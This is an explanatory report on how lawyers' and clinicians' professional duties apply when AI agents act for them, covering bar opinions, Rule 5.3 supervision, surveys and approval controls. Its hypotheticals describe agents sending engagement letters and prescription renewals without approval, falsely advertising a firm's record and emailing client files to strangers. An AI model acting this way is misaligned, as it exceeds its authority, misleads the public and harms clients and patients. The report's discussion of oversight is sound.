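# Professional duties when AI agents act for lawyers and clinicians

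## What duties do lawyers and clinicians owe, and what changes when software can act?

Lawyers and clinicians work under licences that impose duties to clients, patients, courts and the public. Lawyers have always delegated work to associates, paralegals and outside services, and physicians to nurses, medical assistants and laboratories, but they keep their duties when they delegate. If a paralegal misses a filing date or a medical assistant phones in the wrong dose, the lawyer or clinician may still have to answer for how they chose, instructed and supervised that person.

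In recent years both professions have also begun to hand work to software. A generative AI tool produces text or other content on request and leaves any action to the user. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps with limited human direction and can act through other software, such as an email account, a court's filing system or a pharmacy network. American bar bodies have mostly applied their existing rules to both. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), for example, sets out best practices under existing conduct rules for both generative tools and agents. It creates no new obligations, as the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) noted.

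### A tool that drafts and an agent that acts

When a visitor to a law firm's website describes an accident, a generative AI tool can turn the description into a summary and a draft engagement letter, which sets the terms on which a client hires a lawyer. A lawyer reads both and decides whether to send the letter. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) describes a lawyer who instead gives an AI agent the goal of engaging a person as a client. The agent splits this goal into tasks for separate components, which gather the visitor's information, draft the letter, and enter the details into the firm's client records. Because sending the letter serves the goal, the agent may send it without telling the lawyer. In Oregon, a lawyer-client relationship depends on what the client reasonably believes, so the recipient may become a client without the lawyer knowing about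 them.

Prescription renewal is a close parallel in medicine. Suppose a pharmacy asks a clinic to renew a blood-pressure drug that can raise a patient's potassium. A generative tool summarises the chart and drafts a reply for the physician to read and sign. An agent instead opens the chart, checks the medication list and the date of the last visit, and sends the renewal itself. If a scanned letter from another hospital reports a dangerous potassium level, and the agent does not read scanned letters, the patient may collect three months of tablets before anyone reads the letter.

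A drafting tool and an agent may make the same mistake, but a drafting tool's mistake has no effect until someone sends, signs or files the work, so review is part of the process. With an agent, somebody has to build in the review beforehand, as an approval step where the agent stops until a named person permits the next action. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that lawyers are more likely to rely on a system without reviewing its work along the way when it can start tasks and reach outside tools. It also warns that agents can compound invented facts and citations, since a later step may build on an earlier error.

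Agents also need more access than drafting tools do. A lawyer can paste one paragraph into a drafting tool, but an agent that manages correspondence needs access to the mailbox. California's examples of agentic work are revising a pleading over several rounds, preparing responses to an opponent's requests for evidence, coordinating document review and handling client intake. Each of these is hard to do without standing access to files.

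The same product can fall under either definition, depending on its settings. Warren (2026), in *Agentic AI following GenAI's growth trajectory in legal*, described systems that research a law, draft a document, look for pitfalls and revise, stopping for human guidance only where the user wants them to. Even a plain chatbot doesn't always leave the action to its user. Once a firm lets one talk to the public without review, each answer takes effect as the visitor reads it, and the Oregon State Bar thought a chatbot that sounds like a lawyer could by itself lead someone to believe they had hired a lawyer. It is therefore useful to ask what any product can do before a professional sees its output.

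### How many professionals use AI, and how many use agents

Most American lawyers who answer surveys now use AI, with estimates ranging from 62% to 83%. The State Bar of Texas's *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) reported a rise from 30% to 62% in two years. These numbers are probably the best guide to the trend, since the bar asked its own members both times. Among the Texas lawyers who used AI, 63% used ChatGPT, and legal research was the most common task, at 53%. Those who didn't use AI most often cited ethical concerns (59%). Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) drew on responses from more than 700 lawyers. In an industry survey by the business platform 8am, nearly 70% of legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier, according to the ABA Journal. Only 34% worked in firms that had adopted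 AI tools firmwide, which suggests that many lawyers started using the tools before their firms did.

Use of agents is far lower. Bloomberg Law's *Agentic AI, the Next Big Thing, Still Unknown to Many Lawyers* reported a 2025 survey of more than 750 lawyers, in which about 5% had used an agent for work and more than half did not know what one was. Use was higher among in-house counsel (12%) than among law firm lawyers (4%). By April 2026, Warren reported, just under 20% of respondents to a Thomson Reuters Institute survey said their organisations had adopted agents widely, and about half said theirs were planning or considering it. The Daily Record (2026) cited an industry report in which 16% of organisations were using agents, 19% planned to, 30% were considering it and 35% had no plans. These later figures count organisations, while the 2025 survey counted individual lawyers, so they do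 not show that use tripled in a year. Thomson Reuters also sells legal AI products, but its respondents voiced the same hesitation that the Oregon and California bars address. One American lawyer was content to prompt a system and review the result, but thought that agentic AI "removes oversight a step too far".

For physicians, the main source is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February. Of the 1,342 who answered the question about use, 72% said they had brought at least one kind of AI into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The executive summary gives a headline figure of 81% and presents it as the share who use AI at work, but that figure measures "awareness or use" and includes a further 9% who did not know which AI tools their practice offered.

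Most of that use is reading and drafting. Thirty-nine percent of physicians used AI to summarize medical research and care standards, 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, 28% for chart summaries, and 28% for billing or visit documentation. Nineteen percent used it to draft replies to patients' messages and 17% to assist with diagnosis. The association published no separate figure for agents. The closest use in its results is automated insurance pre-authorization, which seeks an insurer's approval before treatment. Of the physicians who considered this relevant to their practice, 43% already had it or expected to have it by the end of 2026.

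### What a lawyer owes

The Model Rules, which the American Bar Association (ABA) drafts and the states adopt, set out American lawyers' main duties. The first is competence. Rule 1.1 requires the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the client's matter reasonably calls for. In 2012 the ABA amended a comment to that rule to say that keeping up with the law includes understanding the benefits and risks of relevant technology. LawSites' *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence* tracks the adoption of that change.

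Rule 1.6, on confidentiality, bars a lawyer from revealing information relating to a client's representation unless the client gives informed consent, the work implies permission, or a listed exception applies. The lawyer must also make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized access to that information. The duty is much broader than attorney-client privilege, the rule of evidence that protects confidential legal communications from compelled disclosure.

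Several rules cover loyalty. Rule 1.7 restricts a lawyer from acting against a current client, or when some other interest would materially limit the lawyer's work. Rule 1.8 covers specific risks, such as business deals with clients, and Rule 1.9 protects former clients. Rule 1.10 usually extends one lawyer's conflict to the whole firm, which lawyers call imputation. Rule 1.18 gives some of this protection to people who consult a lawyer but never hire one, and an intake agent may deal with hundreds of them.

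Two further rules concern supervision. Rule 5.1 requires partners and supervising lawyers to take reasonable steps to see that the firm's other lawyers follow the rules. Rule 5.3 extends this duty to nonlawyer assistance, meaning help from people or services outside the profession.

### What a clinician owes

Clinicians have no single code of this kind. Their duties come from several bodies of law, starting with licensure. State law reserves diagnosis, treatment and prescribing to people who hold the right licence, and it sets different limits for physicians, nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others. Software holds no licence, so unless a state has made an exception, an agent can renew a prescription only under a licensed prescriber's authority.

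In malpractice cases, courts apply the standard of care, which is the skill and care that a reasonable professional would use in the circumstances. Expert witnesses usually establish what that standard required. They have little evidence to draw on for AI, because its full effect on patient outcomes is undetermined, according to a report to the American Medical Association's June 2026 meeting that the association described in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*.

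Clinicians may delegate only tasks that the law allows the delegate to perform, and they must supervise as closely as the task and the delegate require. Privacy law, chiefly the federal statute HIPAA and its regulations, governs who may see and share identifiable health information. Medicine has no close counterpart to the conflict-of-interest rules that bar a law firm from representing both sides of a lawsuit, so one clinic may treat two people who are suing each other.

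### Who makes the rules, and how far they bind

Statutes bind everyone they cover, and only Congress or a state legislature can change them. Conduct rules for lawyers bind in much the same way once a state adopts them, usually by order of its highest court. Until then, the American Bar Association's Model Rules are only a proposal from a voluntary association. The association's *Jurisdictions That Have Adopted the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2018) lists every state except California, which adopted rules that follow the same pattern in November 2018. States change the wording when they adopt the rules, so a lawyer has to read the local version.

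Ethics opinions, in which a bar body explains how it reads the conduct rules on a given question, rank lower. ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, addresses generative AI. Humiston (2024), director of the state office that investigates complaints against Minnesota lawyers, recommended it to them in *Ethics guidance for generative AI use*. Minnesota has been unusually explicit about how much authority such opinions have. In *In re Admonition Issued in Panel File No. 99-42*, a 2001 case, a lawyer challenged an admonition that rested partly on a state board opinion, and the Minnesota Supreme Court had to consider whether violating an opinion could be enough for discipline. The Minnesota Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board now cites that case in *Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board Opinions* and treats its opinions as interpretations that guide lawyers but do not bind the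 court.

Opinions and guidance still often use the word "must". California's guidance does so throughout, and it carries extra weight because the state's supreme court asked for the section on agents, but its authority comes from the rules it interprets. In practice, following a published opinion gives a lawyer good evidence of reasonable care, and a lawyer who ignored one will find it hard to claim they didn't know what was expected.

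Medical association policy has even less legal force. In June 2026, the American Medical Association adopted the principle that AI should assist physicians and not decide autonomously (Physicians Practice, 2026). Later that year, it worked with the Digital Medicine Society to publish a list of five lasting responsibilities of physicians (Medical Economics, *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace*, 2026). The association cannot suspend anyone's licence, but its policies guide its lobbying and may influence a court's or licensing board's view of what the profession expects. State medical boards do have power over licences. Their regulations bind every licensee in the state, and a disciplinary order binds the person it names, but a board's guidance statement is only advice, much like an ethics opinion.

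### Four routes to accountability

When delegated work goes wrong, four kinds of decision-maker may take an interest, and each asks something different.

| Route | Who decides | The question | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional discipline | For lawyers, a disciplinary agency and finally the state's highest court; for clinicians, the state licensing board | Did the professional break a conduct rule or the licensing law? | Reprimand, probation, suspension, loss of licence |
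| Court sanctions | The judge in a pending case | Did a lawyer or party break the court's rules or orders? | Fines, payment of the other side's fees, a struck filing, removal from the case, referral for discipline |
| Civil liability | A judge or jury, unless the parties settle | Did a breach of duty cause harm? | Damages, often paid by an insurer |
| Regulatory penalties | A government agency or attorney general, subject to appeal | Did a person or organisation break a statute or regulation? | Fines, a corrective plan, outside monitoring |

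The conduct rules mostly keep professional discipline separate from malpractice liability. The version on the Nebraska Judicial Branch website provides that breaking a rule should not by itself give anyone grounds to sue or create a presumption that the lawyer breached a legal duty. Similar wording published by the North Dakota Courts states that a breach is a basis for the disciplinary process and that the rules are not designed for civil liability. However, the ABA's model text allows a breach of the rules to serve as evidence that a lawyer fell below the standard of conduct. A disciplinary agency can also act when no client was harmed, whereas a malpractice claim requires harm. Following an ethics opinion therefore addresses only part of a lawyer's legal risk. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) notes that the Oregon opinion concentrates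 on the conduct rules and leaves broader risk management aside.

A single error can open several of these routes. Suppose the intake agent sends its engagement letter to a woman who fell on a broken staircase. She stops looking for a lawyer, nobody at the firm reads the exchange, and the deadline for suing her landlord passes. She can bring a malpractice claim, arguing that she reasonably believed she had a lawyer. The disciplinary agency can ask about diligence, communication and supervision. If the landlord turns out to be a client of the same firm, what she told the agent may bar the firm from defending him against her, and a judge may have to decide whether to remove the firm from the case. If the agent's vendor also exposed her medical details, a state attorney general may investigate under a data-breach statute.

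Renewing the prescription without considering the potassium result could lead to a malpractice suit against the physician and the clinic, and to a complaint to the medical board. If the agent had also sent another patient's record to the pharmacy, federal health officials could investigate under HIPAA. Courts seldom sanction clinicians, but they could here if, for example, the clinic deleted the agent's activity logs after the patient sued. Settling with the patient would not require the board or the federal officials to drop their cases.

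Physicians appear to feel this uncertainty. The American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and willingness to adopt it. Clear liability frameworks had the best average rank, and 31% of the physicians ranked them first.

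## Is an AI agent an assistant, a vendor's service or a tool?

Bar bodies agree that lawyers stay responsible for work they give to an AI agent, but they differ on which rule applies. Some treat the agent as an assistant that the lawyer supervises much like a paralegal. Others treat it as a vendor's service, or as a tool that the lawyer must understand and use competently. Most of the disagreement concerns Model Rule 5.3, whose drafters had human helpers in mind.

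### What Rule 5.3 requires

The rule covers nonlawyers whom a lawyer employs, retains or works with, and it has three paragraphs. Under paragraph (a), partners and other lawyers with similar authority must make reasonable efforts to see that the firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that a nonlawyer's conduct will be compatible with the lawyers' professional obligations. These measures usually include written policies, training and a way to report problems. A managing partner who doesn't make reasonable efforts to put them in place can breach the duty before anyone makes a mistake.

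Paragraph (b) requires the lawyer who directly supervises a nonlawyer to make reasonable efforts to see that this particular person's conduct is compatible with the same obligations. For example, a partner will check a new paralegal's court filings closely but may only sample the routine letters of one who has worked at the firm for ten years.

Under paragraph (c), a lawyer can be responsible for a nonlawyer's conduct only if it would have broken the rules had a lawyer done it. A lawyer who orders such conduct, or ratifies it knowing specifically what was done, is responsible for it. Partners, managers and direct supervisors are also responsible if they learn of it in time to avoid or reduce the harm but fail to take reasonable action. Suppose a paralegal tells a partner on Monday that she has emailed a client's medical records to the wrong law firm. If the partner does nothing and the other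 firm opens the records on Wednesday, he is responsible for the disclosure, even though he neither ordered nor approved it.

The Model Rules define knowledge as actual knowledge, though a disciplinary body may infer it from the circumstances. Paragraph (c) is therefore narrower than the vicarious liability an employer can face in a civil suit.

### From "Assistants" to "Assistance"

In 2012, the ABA changed the last word of the rule's title, "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants", to "Assistance". It did so on the advice of a commission that had studied how technology and globalisation were affecting law practice, and it left the rule's three paragraphs unchanged. The new title was meant to reinforce that the rule applies to independent contractors as well as a firm's employees, according to the Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice*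 (2025).

Examples of outside help in the comments added to the rule in 2012 include an investigator, a company that builds a document database for a lawsuit, a printing or scanning service, and an internet-based service that stores client information. Online storage is the closest of these to an AI agent, since software does nearly all the work and no employee of the provider needs to read the files. If that counts as nonlawyer assistance, an agent that a vendor runs on its own servers arguably does too. However, under the same comments, lawyers should consider the education, experience and reputation of the nonlawyer they hire. A company can have a reputation and experienced staff, so this advice fits the storage provider much better than its software. The 2012 change therefore gives more support to supervising the vendor than to treating the agent itself as an assistant.

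States have not adopted the new title uniformly. Washington and California still use "Assistants". The Arkansas Supreme Court (2025) invited comments on the newer title until 1 August 2025 and then adopted it in *In Re Amendments to the Arkansas Rules of Professional Conduct*. The court also added a paragraph on AI to the preamble to the rules. The paragraph allows lawyers to use "non-human assistance" unless a rule specifies otherwise, but such use does not excuse or mitigate a violation that results from it. The preamble leaves open whether the duty to supervise AI comes from Rule 5.3 or from another rule.

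### How bar bodies classify agents

ABA Formal Opinion 512, the first formal guidance on generative AI from the association's ethics committee, applies existing rules in six areas. WashU Law's *Legal Ethics* lists supervision under Rules 5.1 and 5.3 as one of them. The opinion's analysis of supervision covers people in the firm and outside providers. Managers should set clear policies on how lawyers and staff may use the tools, and supervisors should see that those users are trained and follow the conduct rules. Lawyers should also vet the providers, as earlier ABA opinions had advised for outsourced work and cloud services. The committee was writing about tools that generate content for a person to use, so supervising the user and the provider covered most of the risk. An agent that acts without a user at the keyboard does not fit clearly into either group.

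The Oregon State Bar's opinion on chatbots builds on the advice about providers and applies Rule 5.3 to vendors of chatbot services. It suggests precautions that a firm might take with any contractor: checking references and credentials, learning about the vendor's security policies and hiring practices, and obtaining confidentiality terms. It also advises lawyers to look into other companies whose software the vendor's product relies on. As NWSidebar observed, this approach has lawyers supervise the service provider and does not treat the agent as an "assistant" under the rule. The opinion departs from this approach in its last section, which also relies on Rule 5.3 but recommends that a lawyer approve a chatbot's autonomous actions. Knowing about a vendor's hiring practices would do little to help a lawyer decide whether to let the agent send a particular letter.

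The Alabama State Bar's Formal Opinion 2026-01 classifies AI more directly, as "best understood ethically as a non-lawyer assistant", and compares supervising it to supervising paralegals and law clerks. It advises firms to define in writing which tasks an agent may perform autonomously, and to audit the agent's activity logs for errors and unauthorised actions. It also warns against leaving AI entirely to a staff member who lacks the legal training to spot its mistakes, because the supervising lawyer remains responsible for the work. However, the opinion also tells lawyers to review an AI draft as they would a first-year associate's first draft. Associates are lawyers, and Rule 5.1 governs their supervision. The comparison makes sense as advice on how carefully to read, but it suggests that the bar chose its analogies more for their practical use than to fit agents into one legal category.

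The newest guidance is the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the association's House of Delegates approved on 31 October 2026. Guideline 9D covers supervision of "Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems" under one heading, and Guideline 9E separately covers "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". The headings suggest that lawyers must supervise an automated system whether or not it resembles an employee, and that authority to act calls for further guidance. The guidelines do not amend New York's conduct rules, as Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) pointed out.

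The Washington State Bar Association's ethics committee reached the opposite conclusion about Rule 5.3. In a footnote to Advisory Opinion 202505, it reads both the "Assistants" and "Assistance" versions of the rule as referring to human nonlawyers, including vendors who supply services. Until the rules or their comments are amended, it applies only the duties of competence and confidentiality to a lawyer's use of purely technological "virtual assistants". This is the clearest statement of the view that an agent is a tool. The text of the model rule supports this view well, because it refers to the nonlawyer as a "person".

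Washington still expects a good deal of supervision, but of people rather than AI. In one of the opinion's examples, a senior partner introduces an AI research tool with only a brief email about its basic functions. Gabe, who is working on a divorce case under time pressure, puts the tool's output into a motion without reviewing it thoroughly, and the partner only glances at the motion before filing it. The citations turn out to be unreliable. The committee faults the partner for poor training, a lack of clear policies and inadequate review of Gabe's work. If an agent had prepared and filed the motion without Gabe, most of these criticisms would still apply, but the committee would have to base them on the partner's own duty of competence.

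The State Bar of California also relies on competence, although its 2026 guidance speaks of supervision. A footnote says that "supervise" has its ordinary meaning unless the text refers to Rules 5.1 to 5.3, and that the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents. The part on those three rules addresses the lawyers and staff who use AI. Under this reading, the State Bar can require more oversight as an agent becomes more autonomous without deciding whether software can be a nonlawyer. The guidance also tells junior lawyers not to follow a supervisor's instruction to use an agent in a way that breaks the rules.

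### What turns on the choice

The classification makes little difference to everyday precautions, because a careful firm vets the vendor, limits what the agent can access, trains its staff and checks the agent's work under any of the three. The classification matters more after something has gone wrong, when a disciplinary agency has to identify which rule a lawyer broke.

Suppose an agent on a law firm's website falsely tells visitors that the firm has never lost a case. Rule 7.1 prohibits false or misleading communications about a lawyer's services, whether or not the lawyer knows they are false. If the agent is a tool, the claim is the firm's own advertising, and the lawyer who put the agent on the website is probably responsible for it. If the agent is an assistant, the lawyer can cite Rule 5.3(c) and argue that they neither ordered nor ratified the claim and did not know about it in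 time. The disciplinary agency could still bring a charge under Rule 5.3(a) or (b), but it would have to show that the lawyer did not make reasonable efforts to supervise the agent. Classifying the agent as an assistant therefore gives the lawyer an extra defence in this case, even though it sounds stricter.

The difference is smaller for confidentiality. Rule 1.6(c) already requires only reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized disclosure, and under its comments, a disclosure does not violate that paragraph if the lawyer made such efforts. Under either reading, a lawyer whose agent emails a client's file to a stranger would therefore be judged largely on whether they had made reasonable efforts to prevent it.

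Paragraph (c) works poorly when the delegate acts within seconds. A paralegal who plans to send a misguided settlement letter may mention it to a colleague or leave a draft on the partner's desk. An agent can write the letter and send it to the wrong person before anyone knows it exists. If there is still time to limit the harm when the lawyer finds out, for example by asking the recipient to delete the letter, the duty to take remedial action would apply. But if the other side has already read the client's lowest acceptable offer, the lawyer may be able to do little about it.

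Ordering and ratifying are also hard to apply. When the intake agent in the Oregon opinion sends an engagement letter on its own, the lawyer has ordered the result but left the means to the agent, so it is unclear whether the lawyer ordered the letter. Ratification requires knowledge of the specific conduct, and a lawyer who clicks "approve" on a daily summary of sixty completed tasks may not have that knowledge about any of them. Lawyers therefore have an incentive to read less of the agent's log, because knowing less makes them less likely to be responsible under paragraph (c). Paragraphs (a) and (b) partly counter this incentive, since ignoring the log may show a lack of reasonable effort.

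Conduct rules that depend on a state of mind are also hard to apply to an agent. Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement to a court. If an agent files a brief that relies on an invented case, the question under paragraph (c) is whether a lawyer who did the same thing would have broken the rules. A lawyer who didn't know the case was invented would not have violated that part of Rule 3.3, and it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to know this. Competence is a simpler basis for discipline, because the disciplinary agency can ask directly whether the lawyer should have let the agent file the brief without checking it.

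Some bar bodies use a broader test than actual knowledge. The Alabama State Bar's guidance on the unauthorized practice of law includes cases where the lawyer "knew or should have known" that the AI was giving unsupervised legal advice. New York's version of Rule 5.3, which is binding, also holds supervising lawyers responsible if reasonable supervision would have revealed the conduct in time to prevent or limit the harm. Not reading the agent's log therefore protects a New York lawyer much less than it would under an actual-knowledge test.

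Treating the agent as a vendor's service has a different weakness. If a firm builds its own agent from a freely available model and runs it on its own computers, there may be no outside provider to supervise. Even with a good vendor, the firm may cause a problem by giving the agent access to every lawyer's mailbox when it needs only one.

The comparison with human assistants also has limits. Most paralegals, like agents, have no licence to lose, but they can lose their jobs, face lawsuits or have to explain themselves under oath, which gives them reasons to be careful. They can also learn from a warning, and a supervisor who has seen ten good letters from a paralegal can reasonably infer that the eleventh will probably be good too. A software update, however, may change an agent's behaviour overnight, which is one reason California tells lawyers to reassess their systems periodically. Any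 sanction has to fall on the people who chose, configured or supervised the agent.

One proposal is to build professional duties into the software. The Alabama opinion reproduces ten "commandments" for legal agents that the lawyer Steven Cordero published in December 2025. They include following the conduct rules of every jurisdiction where the supervising lawyer is licensed, never impersonating a human and never inventing sources. Such instructions may make an agent more reliable, but Cordero acknowledges that they can't ensure compliance, and the lawyer would still be responsible if the agent broke them.

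### Whether to adapt the rules or amend them

One reason to adapt the existing rules is that they don't depend on a definition of AI, which could soon be out of date. Duties such as competence and supervision have already outlasted several generations of office technology. In *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, Los Angeles lawyer Morris (2026) preferred this approach to a separate AI rule for that reason. Guidance is also quicker to revise than conduct rules. California replaced its 2023 guidance in May 2026, whereas any change to its conduct rules needs the state supreme court's approval.

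That court prompted the current proposals in August 2025, when it directed the State Bar to consider adding guidance on AI, including agents, to the official comments that accompany the rules. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, reported that the bar's ethics committee had watched live demonstrations of agents before drafting its response. They thought guidance and new comments would be enough to remind lawyers of their duties, unless AI raises problems that existing rules do not adequately address. They accepted that the rules themselves might have to change as the technology develops. In California, comments help to interpret the rules but are not a basis for discipline.

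The proposed comment on Rule 5.3 would require lawyers to instruct and supervise their nonlawyer assistants in the use of technology, including AI. It would cover a paralegal who operates an agent, but not the agent itself. Oversight of the agent would again fall mainly under Rule 1.1, on competence. The State Bar of California's first draft, from March 2026, would have required lawyers to independently review and verify any output of the technology. The June version, in *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), refers instead to professional judgment over "all aspects" of its use, including inputs and outputs. The June wording suits agents better, because an agent's choice of which files to open or whom to email can cause harm before there is a finished document to review.

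Critics think the drafts still neglect agents. The Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* criticized the proposed rules for never using the term "agentic AI", although the court had specifically asked the bar to address it. Morris supported the June draft overall but objected that its supervision comments regulate the people who use these systems and describe no controls for systems that can act. Morris also found the phrase "all aspects" too vague. Read literally, it might require a lawyer to reconstruct hidden computations that nobody can meaningfully inspect, while a lawyer who took it to mean the final product would miss the steps in between.

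Morris's alternative would limit the duty to "material" aspects but expressly include the technology's recommendations, decisions and actions. The amount of review would depend on factors such as the system's autonomy and access, whether its sources are traceable, and the likely consequences of an error. Individual lawyers could reasonably rely on tools and controls that their firm had approved, unless they saw warning signs. Managers would be responsible for vetting vendors, configuring the system and monitoring it. This would help to settle who is at fault when an associate uses an agent that the firm has set up badly. The word "material" is a weakness, because a lawyer may not know what was material until later. For example, leaving one email out of a document search can look trivial until the email turns out to be decisive evidence.

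The proposals are not final. The State Bar of California is accepting further comments on its AI amendments until 12 January 2027, according to its *Public Comment* page.

California's Senate Bill 574 provides that a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI, as quoted in the California Courts Newsroom's *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI* (2026). The bill became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). Rule 5.3 is based on the idea that lawyers may delegate work if they supervise it. Before the bill became law, Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) argued that the provision was an outright prohibition, so supervision would not make a forbidden delegation lawful. Tasks such as drafting advice or communicating with clients might then be off limits to AI.

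Much depends on what counts as delegation. Morris had suggested a comment to the conduct rules under which a lawyer does not delegate the practice of law if they keep independent judgment over material legal decisions and approve material work and actions before they take effect. That reading would allow supervised agents, but a comment cannot override a statute, and the courts may read the ban more strictly. The statute also makes it riskier for California lawyers to compare an agent to an assistant, since lawyers delegate work to assistants.

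The main arguments for amending the rules are consistency between states and binding force. If a firm used the same intake agent in its Portland and Seattle offices, Oregon's bar would analyse it under Rule 5.3, while Washington's would rely on competence and confidentiality. Neither bar's opinion binds a court, and Washington's committee described its reading as provisional until the rules are clearer.

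A fairly small amendment would extend the duty of supervision to automated systems and adopt New York's "should have known" test for them. This would solve the problem of agents that act too quickly for anyone to know what they are doing, without requiring lawyers to approve every step. But if the test applied to all nonlawyer assistance, it would also expose lawyers to discipline for more of their human employees' mistakes, a larger change than AI alone would justify.

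In August 2026, the New York City Bar Association's Emerging Companies and Venture Capital Committee published a policy paper calling for a national framework within the Model Rules. According to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*, the paper concluded that AI tools may assist legal work but "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment". The paper also proposes five factors for lawyers to consider when they use AI on transactional documents. Clio, which sells legal software, called the factors useful in *Beyond the NYC Bar's AI Framework* but objected that they assess AI one document at a time and don't address how to oversee a whole workflow. A test that starts with the document may come too late for an agent that gathers facts, drafts a contract and emails it to the other side.

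A national framework would also take time to reach most lawyers, because each state would have to adopt it. Washington and California have still not replaced "Assistants" with "Assistance", fourteen years after the ABA did.

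## What must a lawyer approve before an agent acts?

Bar bodies disagree about which rule governs an AI agent, but they largely agree on what an agent should not do alone. Their main examples are filing documents in court, giving legal advice and negotiating for a client. They offer less guidance on small steps, such as answering an enquiry or moving a meeting. Few people would call these steps legal work, but they can still commit a firm or harm a client.

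### Acts that need a lawyer

California is strictest about the courts. The State Bar of California tells lawyers not to let AI systems file documents autonomously, communicate with a court or make representations on the lawyer's behalf. A lawyer must review and approve each document before it goes to the court. An agent can still research a motion, draft it, collect the exhibits and fill in the electronic filing form. It might also be allowed to submit the form once a lawyer has read and approved the filing, since the agent would not be filing autonomously, but the guidance doesn't address that case.

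California's limit is less precise outside court. Lawyers must not let an agent make substantive legal determinations or communicate legal advice without "meaningful" supervision and review. The State Bar does not define "meaningful", and this passage doesn't specify whether the review must come before the agent acts. Another passage suggests that it must, because it makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". Read literally, that would include an agent's decision to open one folder before another. The State Bar probably didn't intend this, because it also tells lawyers to increase their oversight as a system becomes more autonomous, which would be pointless if every step already needed approval. However, it separately forbids agents to send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review, so in practice a California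 lawyer needs a human check on almost any email an agent writes about a client's matter.

The Florida Bar is considering a proposed advisory opinion under which agents should never take depositions (the sworn questioning of witnesses before trial), negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment, according to Robert (2026) in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, published on 3 December. For these tasks, a lawyer's approval might not be enough. Suppose a firm that collects unpaid invoices lets an agent bargain with debtors and accept any offer above 80% of the debt. The proposal appears to rule this out because the agent is negotiating, even though a lawyer chose the figure. If the agent only drafts a counteroffer, and a lawyer considers it and decides whether to send it, the lawyer is arguably still negotiating.

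Florida's 2024 opinion on generative AI already directed lawyers not to delegate acts that could constitute the practice of law, including negotiating claims, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers should take these precautions when using artificial intelligence*. The proposal's ban on negotiating applies this idea to software that can negotiate by itself. The proposal also warns about tasks that sound harmless, such as managing a lawyer's calendar. An agent with that job and broad access might read the lawyer's emails, record and transcribe meetings, and write to the people invited. Clients should know when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer.

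None of this is in force yet. The Florida Bar's Board Review Committee on Professional Ethics is due to vote on the proposal in the week of 7 December 2026. If the committee approves it, the Board of Governors will probably take a final vote in the spring. The 2024 opinion went through a similar process. LawNext (2024) reported that the bar's ethics committee circulated a draft in November 2023 and received about a dozen comments, and that the board unanimously approved the opinion in January. Like the 2024 opinion, the new one would be advisory, not binding.

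The Oregon State Bar uses milder language but covers a wider range of acts. It says it "would be prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for a chatbot's autonomous actions, such as emails, letters and texts.

*Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (Katz, 2026) reports that the New York State Bar Association wants its new guidelines to help ensure that legal decisions are "in human hands". But whoever sets up an agent may not recognise a legal decision in advance. For example, sending a standard letter to someone who has asked for help may involve a legal decision, even though it looks like office administration.

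### An engagement letter that nobody approved

The Oregon State Bar's example of an intake agent shows how an engagement letter can make someone a client. Suppose a personal-injury firm has given the agent on its website the goal of signing up new clients. At 9:40 on a Friday evening, a woman who fell on a broken staircase describes her accident. The agent asks for the date, her injuries and her landlord's name, then fills in the firm's standard engagement letter and emails it to her at 9:55. She signs it and cancels her Monday appointment with another lawyer. Her deadline for suing the landlord is the following Thursday.

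Under Oregon's reasonable-belief test, a letter stating the firm's name and fee is strong evidence that she is now a client. The Oregon State Bar recommends clear disclaimers on the website and in the chatbot, but a notice in the chat window would probably matter little if a later letter contradicted it. If she is a client, the firm has owed her competence, diligence and communication since Friday night, even though no one there knows about her.

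Four controls could have changed the outcome, each at a different time.

| Control | When it takes effect | What happens to the letter | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limit: the agent can save drafts but cannot send email | When the firm sets up the agent | It stays in a drafts folder | A promise in the chat window, such as "we will take your case" |
| Approval step: a named lawyer must release each letter | At 9:55, before the agent sends it | It waits until a lawyer has checked the deadline and decided whether to take the case | A lawyer who approves a batch without reading it |
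| Notice to a lawyer: an automatic alert about the conversation | Just after the conversation | It has gone, but the lawyer can phone her before Thursday | An alert that nobody opens until Friday |
| Log: a record of the agent's messages and actions | Whenever somebody reads it | It has gone, but the firm can see what the agent told her | Anything that can no longer be put right |

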